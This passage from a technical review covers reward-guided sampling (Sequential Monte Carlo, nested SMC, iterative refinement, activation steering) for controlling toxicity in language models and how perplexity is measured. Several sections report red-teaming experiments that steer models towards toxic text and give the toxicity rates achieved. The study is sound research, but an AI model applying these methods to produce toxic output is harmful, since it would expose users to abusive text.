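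A third option is to train a separate reward model on unfinished text. Given a real text with added noise, the model learns to predict $\exp(r)$ of the original by minimizing squared error. The logarithm of its prediction then approximates the value function with $\lambda=1$, provided the diffusion model's own texts resemble the training data.

The potential also comes in three kinds. The difference potential uses the change in intermediate reward since the last resampling, like the weights in the previous section. The max potential uses the particle's highest intermediate reward so far, and the sum potential uses the total of them. The last two count the same reward repeatedly, so the final weight has to divide out all the earlier weights. The table shows the exponents at $\lambda=1$ for one text whose reward starts at 0.

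| Stage | Reward | Difference | Max | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First resampling | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Second resampling | −1 | +2 | −1 | −4 |
| Third resampling | −2 | −1 | −1 | −6 |
| Finished text | −1.5 | +0.5 | +3.5 | +11.5 |
| Total | | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

All three potentials have the right total, so they approach the reward-tilted distribution as the number of particles grows. With few particles, they behave differently. The max and sum potentials favour high-scoring particles more strongly at intermediate steps and leave a large correction to the end, when the program may already have dropped the particles it would have favoured.

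If the reward has an upper limit, the difference potential gives a particle that reaches it early lower weights from then on than one still catching up, because the first particle can't improve further. In the image experiments, which compared all three potentials, the max potential produced the images that best matched the prompts. For one of the smaller image models with four particles, the average prompt-fidelity score was 0.540 with max, 0.525 with difference and 0.496 with sum. With eight particles, max and difference were almost level, at 0.569 and 0.566. But max also produced less varied images. The text experiments on fluency used the difference potential, and the toxicity test largely followed their settings.

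### The toxicity experiment

In the toxicity test, Singhal and colleagues steered towards toxic text as a form of red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for a model's bad behaviour before release. They generated 20 continuations of 50 tokens for each of 15 short, neutral prompts, with $\lambda=10$. The program resampled 50 times per text. For MDLM that meant once every 20 steps, the time it takes the model to fill about one position on average. At the end the program returned the highest-scoring particle instead of drawing one in proportion to its weight, which made the selection somewhat stronger than $\lambda=10$ alone would.

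The holdout classifier, a second toxicity classifier that the program didn't use for steering, also evaluated the results. The table shows the share of texts that each classifier labelled toxic, and the perplexity measured with GPT-2 XL.

| System | Steering classifier | Holdout classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, unmodified | 0.3% | 1.9% | 85.3 |
| MDLM, best-of-8 | 3.7% | 10.8% | 84.6 |
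| MDLM, 4 particles, 4 guesses each | 23.0% | 29.0% | 81.0 |
| MDLM, 4 particles, 16 guesses each | 37.0% | 40.2% | 83.0 |
| MDLM, 8 particles, 4 guesses each | 53.4% | 48.3% | 74.3 |
| MDLM, 8 particles, 16 guesses each | 64.7% | 51.7% | 82.9 |
| SSD-LM, unmodified | 0.4% | 1.2% | 23.2 |
| SSD-LM, best-of-8 | 5.0% | 8.1% | 23.0 |
| SSD-LM, gradient guidance | 22.3% | 22.6% | 40.3 |
| SSD-LM, 8 particles, off-the-shelf reward | 25.0% | 29.7% | 23.9 |
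| SSD-LM, 8 particles, learned reward | 39.0% | 38.0% | 26.9 |

The starting rate for MDLM is very uncertain, because 0.3% of 300 texts is one text. The results are averages over three runs, so the figure may be based on about three texts in 900, which would be compatible with a true rate from below 0.1% to about 1%. Given this uncertainty, it would be unwise to call the increase "200-fold".

The best-of-N results give a second estimate of the starting rate. If every draw has the same chance of being toxic, the best-of-8 rate of 3.7% implies about 0.5% per draw, and the best-of-4 rate of 2.2% implies nearly 0.6%. At 0.5% per draw, best-of-N would need about 150 draws to reach 53% and about 200 to reach 65%. Resampling reached those rates with eight particles, which is far fewer even if the estimated starting rate is off by a factor of two.

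Extra classifier calls offset part of the saving. Scoring four guesses for each of eight particles at 50 resamplings takes 1,600 calls, compared with 8 for best-of-8. With 16 guesses per particle, it takes 6,400. The toxicity classifier is a RoBERTa model, and the compute it uses is not negligible next to that of a 170-million-parameter language model, though the language model has to run hundreds of times per text.

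Extra particles seem to be a better use of computation than extra guesses. Doubling the particles from four to eight raised MDLM's rate from 23.0% to 53.4%, while quadrupling the guesses raised it only to 37.0%. SSD-LM shows a similar pattern, reaching 25.0% with eight particles and the off-the-shelf reward, and 15.2% with four particles and the learned reward.

Gradient guidance, the comparison method for SSD-LM, uses the classifier's gradient to push the noisy logits towards toxicity at each step, which is possible because SSD-LM works with continuous numbers. Its toxicity rate is close to that of resampling with eight particles and the off-the-shelf reward, but its perplexity is 40.3, compared with 23.9 for resampling. Combining the two methods, by guiding each particle with the gradient of the learned reward and then resampling, raised the toxicity rate to 56.3%. Gradient guidance is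 also slower. In the image tests with Stable Diffusion 1.5, it took 20 seconds per image, while resampling with four particles took 8.1.

Differences of a few points in this experiment don't mean much. Each row uses the same 15 prompts, and the paper reports some figures inconsistently, giving MDLM's unmodified perplexity as 79.2 in one place and 85.3 in another. The gap between best-of-8 and eight resampled particles is much too large to come from these problems. It also appears with the holdout classifier, although the gains for the strongest settings are smaller there.

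### Nested SMC

In the version that Singhal's team tested, the diffusion model moves each particle forward without any regard to the reward, and resampling then removes the bad results. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues try to improve the moves themselves with nested SMC, a method from computational statistics. At every step, the program does the following for each of the $N$ particles:

1. It draws $M$ candidate versions of the next, slightly fuller text.
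2. It weights each candidate by the estimated change in value.
3. It keeps one candidate, drawn in proportion to these weights.
4. It gives the particle a new weight equal to the average over all $M$ candidates.

If four candidates have weights of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 4, the program keeps the last with a probability of 67%, and the particle's weight is 1.5. Ordinary SMC would have drawn only one candidate, with a 25% chance of getting the one with weight 4. The particle's weight would then have been 0.5, 1 or 4, so resampling would have responded partly to noise.

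A "fully adapted" version computes the averages before resampling. The program then chooses which particles to copy by how promising their candidates are, and each copy draws its own candidate. Two copies of the same particle can therefore differ from the start, whereas in basic nested SMC they're identical until the next move.

The method needs correct weights. The tutorial algorithm with the missing division, mentioned in the previous section, comes from Uehara and colleagues, who also call it "nested SMC". In a diffusion model, the missing division gives the first guess at a text, made when nearly everything is masked, as much influence as the last. When Yadala Chanchu's team steered towards toxicity, the average reward of the guesses rose during generation with the correct weights but not with the tutorial's.

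The team also departs from Singhal's method by applying $\lambda$ to each guess before averaging, as the definition of the value function requires, whereas the formula above averages first. The order matters a lot at $\lambda=10$. For example, when the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's toxicity probability, one unfinished text might have one guess with a toxicity of 0.9 and three with almost none, while a second has four guesses of 0.3. Averaging first gives the second text about 18 times as much weight as the first. Applying $\lambda$ first gives the first text nearly 15,000 times as much weight as the second, because the first text has a real chance of a very toxic ending and the target distribution consists mostly of such endings. Both rules approach the same target with enough particles, but applying $\lambda$ first should require fewer when the promising endings are rare.

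The experiments again steered MDLM towards toxicity, with $\lambda=10$, the same kind of neutral prompts and the same two classifiers. There were 150 texts per setting. With four particles, eight candidates and four guesses, ordinary SMC had a toxicity rate of 0.25, nested SMC 0.39 and the fully adapted version 0.40. (The perplexities printed beside these rates appear to come from separate runs that rewarded fluency, so they don't show what steering towards toxicity costs.)

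The ordinary SMC results are also a rough replication of Feynman–Kac steering. With four and eight particles, Yadala Chanchu's team found rates of 0.25 and 0.57, compared with 0.23 and 0.53 for Singhal's team. When the teams used 16 guesses, the rates were 0.31 and 0.67, compared with 0.37 and 0.65. The agreement is close for such small samples, especially as the newer study used only 50 diffusion steps and the older one about 1,000.

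Nesting helps less when the rest of the procedure improves. With eight particles and four guesses, the rate rose from 0.57 to 0.70 with nested SMC and to 0.68 with the fully adapted version. With eight particles and 16 guesses, it rose from 0.67 to 0.74 with both. All three methods scored 0.59 in that second setting on the independent holdout classifier. The smaller setting with four candidates did a little better there, at 0.64 for nested SMC. The paper's summary that nested methods consistently outperform ordinary SMC is fair for the classifier that steers them, but the holdout results support it only partly.

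Adding candidates also helped only up to a point. With eight particles, nested SMC's rate rose from 0.57 with one candidate to 0.71 with eight candidates, and was 0.70 with 32. The number of particles mattered most in this study too.

Yadala Chanchu's team compares the methods at equal numbers of diffusion model runs and assumes that classifier calls take little compute. Drawing more candidates adds no runs, since they all come from probabilities the program already has, but the classifier must score every candidate. With four particles, eight candidates and four guesses, nested SMC could require up to 128 scores per step, compared with 16 for ordinary SMC. If the comparison also counted classifier calls, nested SMC would have much less of an advantage, or perhaps none.

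Control weakened when the classifier judged a longer passage. The table gives the toxicity rates for eight particles.

| Method | 50 tokens judged | 100 tokens judged | 300 tokens judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SMC | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Nested SMC | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Fully adapted | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

In a longer passage, more of the text is still guesswork at any early step, so an early score is a poorer guide to the final one. Basic nested SMC lost its whole advantage at 300 tokens. The fully adapted version kept more of its advantage, presumably because its copies stay more varied, though this result comes from one setting with 150 texts. Most other results in this field come from passages of 20 to 50 tokens and, given this decline, may not apply to text of ordinary length.

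### Resampling as a correction to guidance

Resampling can also repair other steering methods. Lee, Jeha and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Guidance for Discrete Diffusion with Sequential Monte Carlo*, start from guidance, which changes how likely the diffusion model is to move from one unfinished text to another. If $\zeta$ is the desired attribute and the model would move from $x$ to $y$ at the rate $R(x,y)$, guidance uses

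$$R^{\alpha}(x,y)=R(x,y)\left(\frac{p(\zeta\mid y)}{p(\zeta\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $p(\zeta\mid x)$ is the probability that a text completed from $x$ will have the attribute. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the strength, as $\lambda$ does with a logarithmic reward.

This guidance is exact at $\alpha=1$ for a masked model, because the model starts from the same fully masked text whatever the attribute. At any other strength it misses the intended distribution, because it averages the attribute's probability over a text's possible completions and then raises that average to the power $\alpha$. The correct formula raises each probability to that power before averaging. Suppose half of one text's completions certainly have the attribute and half certainly don't, while every completion of another text has it with probability 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, so guidance treats the two texts alike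 at any strength. At $\alpha=4$, the correct rates would favour the first text by a factor of eight, since the average of the fourth powers is 0.5 for the first and 0.0625 for the second.

The correction runs several particles with the guided rates and weights each one by the ratio of its path's probability under the intended target to that path's probability under guidance. It resamples when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. As with ordinary SMC, the result approaches the target as the number of particles grows.

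The clearest evidence comes from artificial distributions small enough to compute the target exactly. For texts of two tokens with a vocabulary of 100, the average KL divergence from the target was 1.7 with the correction and 6.7 with guidance alone. With a vocabulary of 200, the figures were 5.9 and 12.9. The correction helped in both cases but was still far from exact. Part of the remaining divergence must come from estimating the distribution from only 50,000 samples, since a vocabulary of 200 allows 40,000 possible texts.

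The researchers claim strong control on real text, with lower perplexity than guidance-based methods. But their method needs more preparation than the others in this section. To obtain the guided rates for text, they fine-tune the diffusion model on inputs that include the desired attribute. Although generation uses no gradients, a new attribute can require new training, and an off-the-shelf classifier isn't enough.

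### Steering away from toxicity by revising the text

SMC can drop a bad particle but can't repair it. With a masked model, an offensive word stays in the text once the program has filled it in, and everything else in that particle is lost with it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Through Iterative Refinement*, let the program revise instead. At a chosen step it masks some of the filled positions again at random, lets the model refill them, and compares the intermediate reward of the revised text $x'$ with that of the old text $x$. It accepts the revision with probability

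$$\min\left(1,\ \exp\left(\frac{r(x')-r(x)}{\alpha}\right)\right)$$

In this method, a smaller $\alpha$ means stronger steering, so $1/\alpha$ corresponds to $\lambda$. The program always accepts an increase in reward and sometimes accepts a decrease, which keeps it from getting stuck. With $\alpha=0.1$, it would accept a drop in reward from 0.8 to 0.7 37% of the time, and a drop from 0.8 to 0.3 less than 1% of the time. After several rounds, it moves to the next diffusion step.

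This is a version of the Metropolis algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution by making small random changes. With enough rounds, the unfinished text at each step provably follows the correct reward-tilted distribution, even if the starting distribution was bad. In practice, the program runs only a few rounds.

The paper tested steering away from toxicity on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, many times the size of MDLM. The reward was the classifier's probability that the text was not toxic. The team took the 15 prompts with the highest toxicity scores from RealToxicityPrompts and generated 20 continuations for each. With four times the computation of ordinary generation, iterative refinement brought the share of toxic texts below 10%. At that budget and above, it outperformed best-of-N, Feynman–Kac steering and two other methods.

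This is direct evidence that revising text during generation can reduce toxicity on extremely difficult prompts, but the test used only 15 such prompts. Each prompt accounts for 20 of the 300 texts, or 6.7%, so a failure rate just under 10% could mean that one prompt almost always failed and the others almost never did, or that every prompt failed occasionally. A user's retry would help only in the second case. For this test, the paper reports no perplexity and mentions no holdout classifier.

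Lee and colleagues also noticed that the model tended to make texts less toxic by finishing the sentence as if it were quoting someone else. A reader might well find a quoted insult less offensive than a direct one, but the offensive words may still be there, and whether the text counts as a success depends on the classifier.

The paper's other toxicity tests steer generation towards toxic text. On MDLM, iterative refinement using four times the computation of ordinary generation matched Feynman–Kac steering using 32 times as much. These figures count a classifier call the same as a run of the diffusion model, which is stricter than the nested SMC study's accounting.

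On LLaDA-8B, the gain came more from repeated revision than from choosing among many candidates at once. The team kept the total at 32 candidates and varied how they were split across rounds of revision. One round of 32 candidates produced 3.3% toxic texts, eight rounds of four produced 54.0%, and 32 rounds of one produced 34.3%.

The timing of revisions also matters. Spending MDLM's whole revision budget near the beginning of generation, with 90% of the steps still to go, produced toxic text 7.0% of the time. Spending it near the end, with 10% to go, raised the figure to 37.6%, and spreading it evenly over all steps gave 65.0%. Late revisions steer the text toward toxicity better than early ones, probably because the classifier is then scoring a nearly finished text, so judging a change takes less guesswork.

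### Why success in one direction does not establish the other

Resampling has less information to work with when steering away from toxicity than when steering towards it. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability for the desired class, $\lambda$ is 10, and the classifier gives the model's guesses at two finished texts toxicities of 1% and 5%. Steering towards toxicity gives the second text $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, times the weight of the first, while steering away gives the first only $(0.99/0.95)^{10}$, or about 1.5, times the weight of the second.

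On ordinary prompts, a program that steers towards toxicity gets a very strong signal from the first hint of an insult, while one that steers away gets almost none until a guess is clearly toxic. The lack of signal may not matter, since most continuations of such prompts are harmless and best-of-N filters out the few that aren't. Singhal's and Yadala Chanchu's experiments used neutral prompts, so they can't show whether resampling would be better than best-of-N at removing toxicity.

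The tests that steer towards toxicity are most comparable to steering away from it on prompts where almost everything the model writes is toxic, because the weights are just as unequal. If the best MDLM result carried over exactly to such prompts, the share of toxic texts would fall from nearly 100% to about 35%. That would be a large improvement, but 35% is still too high for a good safety filter.

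Steering towards toxicity is easier than steering away from it, because one offensive word can make a whole text toxic. A program steering towards toxicity has nearly finished once it fills in such a word, since the word then stays in place. To steer away, the program has to keep every position clean until the last step, and a particle that looks harmless halfway through can still end up toxic. Revision should help more with steering away, since it can remove an offensive word, but the tests described here don't compare the two directions on the same prompts.

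The direction of steering also changes which classifier mistakes matter. Steering towards toxicity favours texts that the classifier labels toxic, including harmless texts it mislabels, while steering away favours texts that it labels non-toxic, including toxic ones it misses. If a holdout classifier agrees with most of the toxic labels in the first kind of test, that agreement provides no estimate of how many toxic texts would be missed in the second.

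## How much does toxicity control raise perplexity?

Toxicity control can leave perplexity almost unchanged or multiply it several times, depending on the method and how strongly it steers. Simple arithmetic gives the increase that a filter with a perfect classifier would cause, which is a useful reference point.

### What an exact filter costs

Suppose all texts have the same length and a share $t$ of them are toxic. Write $S_{\text{clean}}$ and $S_{\text{toxic}}$ for the average surprise per token in the two kinds of text. The average over everything the model writes is $S=(1-t)S_{\text{clean}}+t\,S_{\text{toxic}}$. Exact rejection sampling returns only clean texts, in their original proportions, so the average becomes $S_{\text{clean}}$. The change is

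$$S_{\text{clean}}-S=t\,(S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{toxic}})$$

If 10% of texts are toxic and clean texts are more surprising than toxic ones by 0.2 nats per token, filtering out the toxic texts raises average surprise by 0.02 nats per token. A perplexity of 20 becomes $20\times e^{0.02}$, or about 20.4. On a prompt where 90% of continuations are toxic, the same gap would raise perplexity from 20 to about 23.9. If toxic texts are more surprising than clean ones, filtering lowers perplexity.

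This holds for any evaluator model, because a filter selects texts without changing them. When texts differ in length, $t$ is the share of tokens that belong to toxic texts. Some papers average the perplexities of individual texts instead of their surprise, and the same formula applies with that substitution.

The increase in perplexity also has an upper limit. Because surprise can't be negative, $S_{\text{clean}}$ is at most $S/(1-t)$. If 10% of texts are toxic and the starting perplexity is 20, exact filtering can't raise perplexity above 27.9, even if the toxic texts are completely predictable.

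### Where larger increases come from

A method that doubles perplexity on ordinary prompts must be doing more than removing toxic texts. One common reason is that it forces the model to use unlikely words. Suppose a program blocks a token partway through a phrase, and the model has to replace a word that had a probability of 20% with one that had 0.5%. That adds 3.7 nats at one position. Averaged over a 20-token text, it adds 0.18 nats per token, nine times the increase in the example above, and raises perplexity by 20%. An exact sampler would mostly avoid the problem by making openings that lead to such replacements less likely.

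A poor value estimate can raise perplexity even if it isn't biased towards strange words. Suppose the model gives two harmless words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the estimate is pure noise that multiplies the odds of one word by 7.4, with each word equally likely to get the boost. The more likely word is then chosen 77% of the time instead of 90%, and the average surprise at that position rises from 0.33 to 0.62 nats. If a third of positions were like this, perplexity would rise by about 10% with no effect on toxicity.

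Steering can also be too strong. At $\beta=500$ in Reward-Augmented Decoding, a difference of 0.01 in predicted reward multiplies a token's odds by 148, so trivial differences in reward between harmless words determine which one is sampled. Saglam and Kalogerias reran the method on GPT-2 Large with the challenging subset of RealToxicityPrompts. Raising $\beta$ from 10 to 50 halved the expected maximum toxicity, from 0.419 to 0.209, and raised perplexity from 4.39 to 5.50. Raising $\beta$ from 100 to 500 lowered toxicity only from 0.134 to 0.062, but raised perplexity from 7.21 to 35.79.

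Finally, the reward itself may favour odd text. If a method gives each text a weight $w$, and the text has a surprise per token of $s$, the average surprise changes by

$$\Delta S=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,s)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

The covariance is taken over the model's own texts of equal length. The formula for the exact filter is a special case. Perplexity rises when surprising texts tend to get higher weights. For example, suppose 1% of texts are garbled, with 2 nats more surprise per token than the rest, and the classifier gives them its best scores. Best-of-4 raises their share to 4% and perplexity by 6%, while best-of-64 raises their share to 47% and multiplies perplexity by 2.5.

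### Perturbing the prompt vectors

Saglam and Kalogerias measured how much fluency several fairly recent models lose when steered away from toxicity. Their method, TIDE, adjusts the prompt vectors by trial and error, as described earlier. In each round, it scores continuations from 8 or 16 perturbed versions of the prompt and moves the vectors a fixed distance away from toxicity. It stops as soon as a continuation scores below 0.5, or after ten rounds.

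The experiment used 1,199 challenging prompts, with three 20-token continuations per prompt and a temperature of 0.1. A larger model from the same family computed the perplexity. Toxicity probability here means the chance that at least one of the three continuations scores above 0.5.

| Model | Toxicity probability before | After | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.617 | 0.060 | 3.54 | 5.21 |
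| Gemma 2 2B | 0.588 | 0.002 | 3.36 | 4.57 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.639 | 0.003 | 4.13 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.295 | 0.003 | 4.28 | 4.20 |

Perplexity rose by 34% to 47% on three of the models and fell slightly on Qwen. The increase was much smaller on prompts that rarely lead to toxic text. On AttaQ, a benchmark where the unmodified models' toxicity probabilities were between 2% and 10%, perplexity rose by 3% or less for all four models. On BOLD, where toxic continuations were even rarer, it stayed the same or fell by less than 1%. The formula for exact filtering predicts a smaller increase when there is less toxic text to remove.

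The formula also helps to judge the larger increases. GPT-2's continuations of the challenging prompts had an average toxicity score of 0.495, so if the scores are well calibrated, about half of them were toxic. An exact filter would raise average perplexity from 4.13 to 5.53 only if the clean continuations averaged 5.5 and the toxic ones 2.7. That is possible, since an abusive prompt can make the next insult very predictable, especially at such a low temperature. Until someone reports separate perplexities for the unmodified model's clean and toxic texts, it's unclear how much of the 34% increase comes from the method itself and how much comes from clean text being less predictable after such prompts.

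TIDE also limits how far the prompt vectors can move, pulling them back if their cosine similarity to the originals falls below a threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Saglam and Kalogerias tried thresholds from 0 to 0.95 on GPT-2 and Qwen. Higher thresholds kept the text closer to what the unmodified model would write, which made it more fluent but also more toxic. The researchers chose a loose threshold of 0.2 for the main experiments. Even so, converting the final vectors back into tokens always gave the original prompt, so the method never swapped an offensive word for a milder one.

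The size of the perturbations and the number of samples had less regular effects. Drawing more samples sometimes made toxicity and perplexity worse, even though it should make the gradient estimate more accurate. The gradient gives the best direction for a small step, but following it for several steps doesn't necessarily produce the best text.

The comparison with other methods somewhat favors TIDE, because TIDE uses the Perspective API, which also provides the toxicity scores in the main results, whereas Reward-Augmented Decoding uses its own reward model. On GPT-2, at perplexities of about 5.5, TIDE had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.156 and Reward-Augmented Decoding 0.209. Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier that neither method had used, scored the same texts at 0.114 and 0.121. On Llama, its scores were 0.123 and 0.127. With Detoxify, TIDE kept a clear lead only on Qwen and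 Gemma.

The comparison omits best-of-N sampling with the Perspective API, which would have been the most informative method to include. With eight perturbed prompts and an average of 3.17 rounds, TIDE generates about 29 continuations of a challenging prompt with GPT-2 before it stops. Best-of-N could instead draw 29 ordinary continuations and keep the least toxic. At a temperature of 0.1 those continuations would be nearly identical, but best-of-N could sample at a higher temperature.

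In a further test at a temperature of 1.0, with 25 continuations per prompt, TIDE reduced the toxicity probability to zero for both GPT-2 Large and Qwen. Perplexity rose from 7.66 to 13.98 on GPT-2 and from 7.59 to 7.87 on Qwen. On GPT-2, Reward-Augmented Decoding with $\beta=100$ had a lower perplexity of 12.22 but a toxicity probability of 0.226.

A rate of exactly zero is surprising. The program averaged eight scores at each evaluation to reduce noise, and a prompt whose continuations average below 0.5 should still produce some that score above 0.5. The reported texts may therefore be ones that had already passed the classifier, in which case the method works partly as a filter. It also needs many generations, with 72 per round and about 160 in an average run on GPT-2. With 160 independent draws, a plain filter would find a clean text 99% of the time even if only 3% of continuations were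 clean.

### Steering the model's internal activity

Other recent methods steer the model's internal computation during generation instead of resampling. Their results show how perplexity changes as steering gets stronger.

In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) modify the output of attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one token to another. They estimate how much each head contributes to toxic output and select at most a few dozen for their main experiments. During generation, they add a fixed vector, scaled by a number $\alpha$, to the output of each selected head. The vector is the average difference between the head's activity on non-toxic and toxic versions of the same sentences.

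Steering four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters away from toxicity on three datasets lowered the average Detoxify score by 10% to 49% and raised perplexity by 0% to 16%. Perplexity was computed with the unmodified model, so it partly measures how far the text departs from what that model would normally generate. An earlier version of the technique, which selects the attention heads that best predict toxicity, usually removed less toxicity. On one dataset it raised LLaMA-3-8B's perplexity from 13.01 to 19.42, while the new selection method raised it to 13.02.

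Fluency falls sharply when the steering is too strong. The table shows some results on ParaDetox, a dataset of toxic sentences with non-toxic rewrites. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated fluency on a three-point scale, where higher is better.

| Model | Heads | α | Toxicity score | Perplexity | Rated fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | none | – | 0.475 | 13.00 | 1.47 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 72 | 5 | 0.323 | 13.97 | 1.28 |
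| LLaMA-3-8B | 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.88 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | none | – | 0.310 | 9.42 | 1.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 2 | 0.289 | 9.47 | 1.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 5 | 0.046 | 71.76 | 0.30 |

Toxicity came close to zero only at the two settings where the text became incoherent, presumably because nonsense is rarely offensive. Ranking settings by toxicity alone would put these two first. The range of settings that preserves fluency also differs between models and is hard to predict. With ten heads and $\alpha=5$, Mistral's perplexity was 9.39, slightly below the unmodified model's. Adding eight more heads at the same strength raised it to 71.76.

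Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, adjust the next-token probabilities by comparing the model's layers. A language model normally predicts the next token from its last layer, but one can also compute a prediction from any earlier layer. DSCD looks for the layer whose predictions are most associated with unsafe text, a contrasting "safety" layer, and the layer whose predictions differ most from the final one. It combines the three to estimate which tokens are undesirable and makes those less likely. To protect fluency, it considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability.

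The DSCD paper claims state-of-the-art fluency, but it measures fluency with a score based on n-grams (short runs of words) rather than with perplexity. An n-gram score typically responds more to repetition than to improbable words, so it can't be converted into an increase in perplexity. On SafeEdit, a set of adversarial questions, DSCD raised the average share of safe replies from Llama-2-7B-chat from 57.5% to 65.9% and lowered the fluency score from 7.33 to 6.87. For Mistral-7B, it raised the safe share from 43.3% to 51.3% and lowered fluency from 7.22 to 6.03. A competing method that edits the model's weights was less fluent (5.85 on Llama-2) but gave safe replies 95.2% of the time, so the results don't show which method would be more fluent at the same level of safety.

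Producing safe replies is also a different goal from producing non-toxic continuations. A polite refusal counts as safe, and refusals are usually fluent and highly predictable. The change in perplexity when a chat model is made to refuse more often is therefore a poor guide to the change when a model has to continue an offensive sentence inoffensively.

### Why published tables mislead

Differences between experiments can easily be larger than the effect of the control method. Unmodified GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 11.31 in Deng and Raffel's table and 25.57 in the table by Yidou-Weng and colleagues. Yet both tables give 60.03 for GeDi and 32.58 for PPLM. If the whole experiment had changed between the two papers, those figures should have changed too.

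Deng and Raffel's perplexities for DExperts and GeDi match those in Liu and colleagues' paper, so that paper's 25.45 is the right baseline for both methods. The 11.31 probably comes from Deng and Raffel's other main source, a paper on a retraining method called Quark, or from a new run.

Deng and Raffel say they closely followed Liu and colleagues' setup, with 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and GPT-2 XL as the evaluator. The difference between 11.31 and 25.45 is therefore more likely to come from sampling or averaging than from the choice of evaluator. Sampling does affect perplexity; in Deng and Raffel's results at $\beta=10$, choosing among 50 tokens instead of 20 raised it by a third.

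The method of averaging can matter just as much. Suppose that, of ten equally long texts, nine have a perplexity of 10 and one has a perplexity of 160. The mean of the ten perplexities is 25, but averaging the surprise first and then taking the exponential gives 13.2. Papers often report "average perplexity" without specifying the method.

The next table compares each method with its own baseline and with the other experiment's baseline. All four methods steered GPT-2 Large away from toxicity.

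| Method | Perplexity | Matching baseline | Increase | Added surprise per token | Change against the wrong baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-Augmented Decoding (k = 20, β = 50) | 13.06 | 11.31 | 15% | 0.14 nats | −49% (25.45) |
| LTLA | 29.81 | 25.57 | 17% | 0.15 nats | +164% (11.31) |
| DExperts | 32.41 | 25.45 | 27% | 0.24 nats | +187% (11.31) |
| GeDi | 60.03 | 25.45 | 136% | 0.86 nats | +431% (11.31) |

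DExperts raises GPT-2's perplexity by 27%, although it appears to nearly triple it in Deng and Raffel's table. Reward-Augmented Decoding still does better, with a 15% increase, but the difference is much smaller than the table's perplexities of 13.06 and 32.41 suggest. GeDi's increase is large however the figures are read. Exact filtering could explain it only if more than a fifth of GPT-2's texts on these non-toxic prompts were toxic and every one of those toxic texts were completely predictable.

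Comparing percentage increases is better than comparing raw perplexities, but it doesn't fully correct for the different baselines. The two baselines probably reflect different sampling rules, and a rule that keeps only the most likely tokens allows fewer strange ones. The same steering could therefore raise perplexity by 15% under one rule and 25% under another.

A mismatch in sampling settings can also make a method look too good. Yidou-Weng and colleagues list a perplexity of 12.97 for FUDGE, which predicts whether an unfinished text will have the desired attribute. That is about half the perplexity of unmodified GPT-2 in the same table. FUDGE's output is also less varied, so they suspect that it writes safe but monotonous text. They may be right, but 12.97 is close to GPT-2's score in Deng and Raffel's table. If the FUDGE figure comes from another paper, tighter sampling there could explain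 both the low perplexity and some of the lost variety.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison runs every method on the same base model and prompts and scores all the results with one evaluator. Saglam and Kalogerias scored the unmodified models' continuations twice, first with a larger model from each model's own family and then with Qwen3 14B. Gemma's perplexity rose from 3.36 to 5.31 and Llama's from 3.54 to 4.46, while Qwen's fell from 4.28 to 4.09. Changing only the evaluator moved Gemma from the most fluent of the four models to the least fluent. They conclude that each family should have its own evaluator. That makes sense for comparing methods on one model, but it means that perplexities for different models aren't on the same scale.

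The texts being compared must also be equally long. In Yidou-Weng and colleagues' experiments, unmodified GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 25.57 over 20 tokens and 13.74 over 1,000, because more context makes later words easier to predict. A method that tends to end its texts early could look less fluent for that reason alone.

Sampling settings affect both how much a method raises perplexity and how much it reduces toxicity. Saglam and Kalogerias also tested SASA, which uses the model's internal representations to steer tokens away from toxicity. With $\beta=50$ and a temperature of 1.0, SASA reduced GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity from 0.912 to 0.501. At a temperature of 0.1, the reduction was only from 0.591 to 0.580, because the model already gave one token so much probability that a moderate adjustment made little difference. DExperts did little better at the lower temperature, with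 a score of 0.527.

A perplexity comparison is fair only if the unmodified and controlled models use the same sampling rule. Reward-Augmented Decoding lowered Qwen's perplexity from 7.59 to 6.47 in the high-temperature test, while expected maximum toxicity barely changed, at 0.577 compared with 0.589. The most likely explanation is that the method samples only from the most probable tokens, which lowers perplexity with or without a reward.

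A study should also report average surprisal under the evaluator model separately for the unmodified model's clean and toxic texts. This requires no new generation, since the texts and their scores already exist. The comparison shows how much exact filtering would raise perplexity on those prompts, and any further increase comes from the control method.

Researchers also need to vary the strength of each method and plot the whole trade-off curve, because almost any method can lower toxicity further at a higher perplexity. On Llama, for example, TIDE had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.184 at a perplexity of 5.21. Reward-Augmented Decoding with $\beta=50$ had 0.240 at 4.47, which could look clearly worse on toxicity or clearly better on fluency. With $\beta=75$ it had 0.194 at 5.19, almost level with TIDE.

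## Do human readers agree with perplexity about fluency?

Perplexity matches human judgments of fluency when text is incoherent, but often doesn't when text reads more or less normally. It can rise by a third or more with no visible loss of quality, and it can stay level while other measures of quality get worse. Evidence from human readers is limited, though, and most of it concerns methods other than resampling.

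### Why a low perplexity can mislead

Suppose a system writes texts with the distribution $q$, and the evaluator model gives texts the probabilities $p$. The average surprise that the evaluator records is then the sum of two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[-\ln p(x)\right]=H(q)+D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term, $H(q)$, is the entropy of the system's output, which measures how varied its texts are. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the system's distribution of texts is from the evaluator's. A system can therefore lower its perplexity by matching the evaluator more closely or by producing less varied text, and the total doesn't show which happened.

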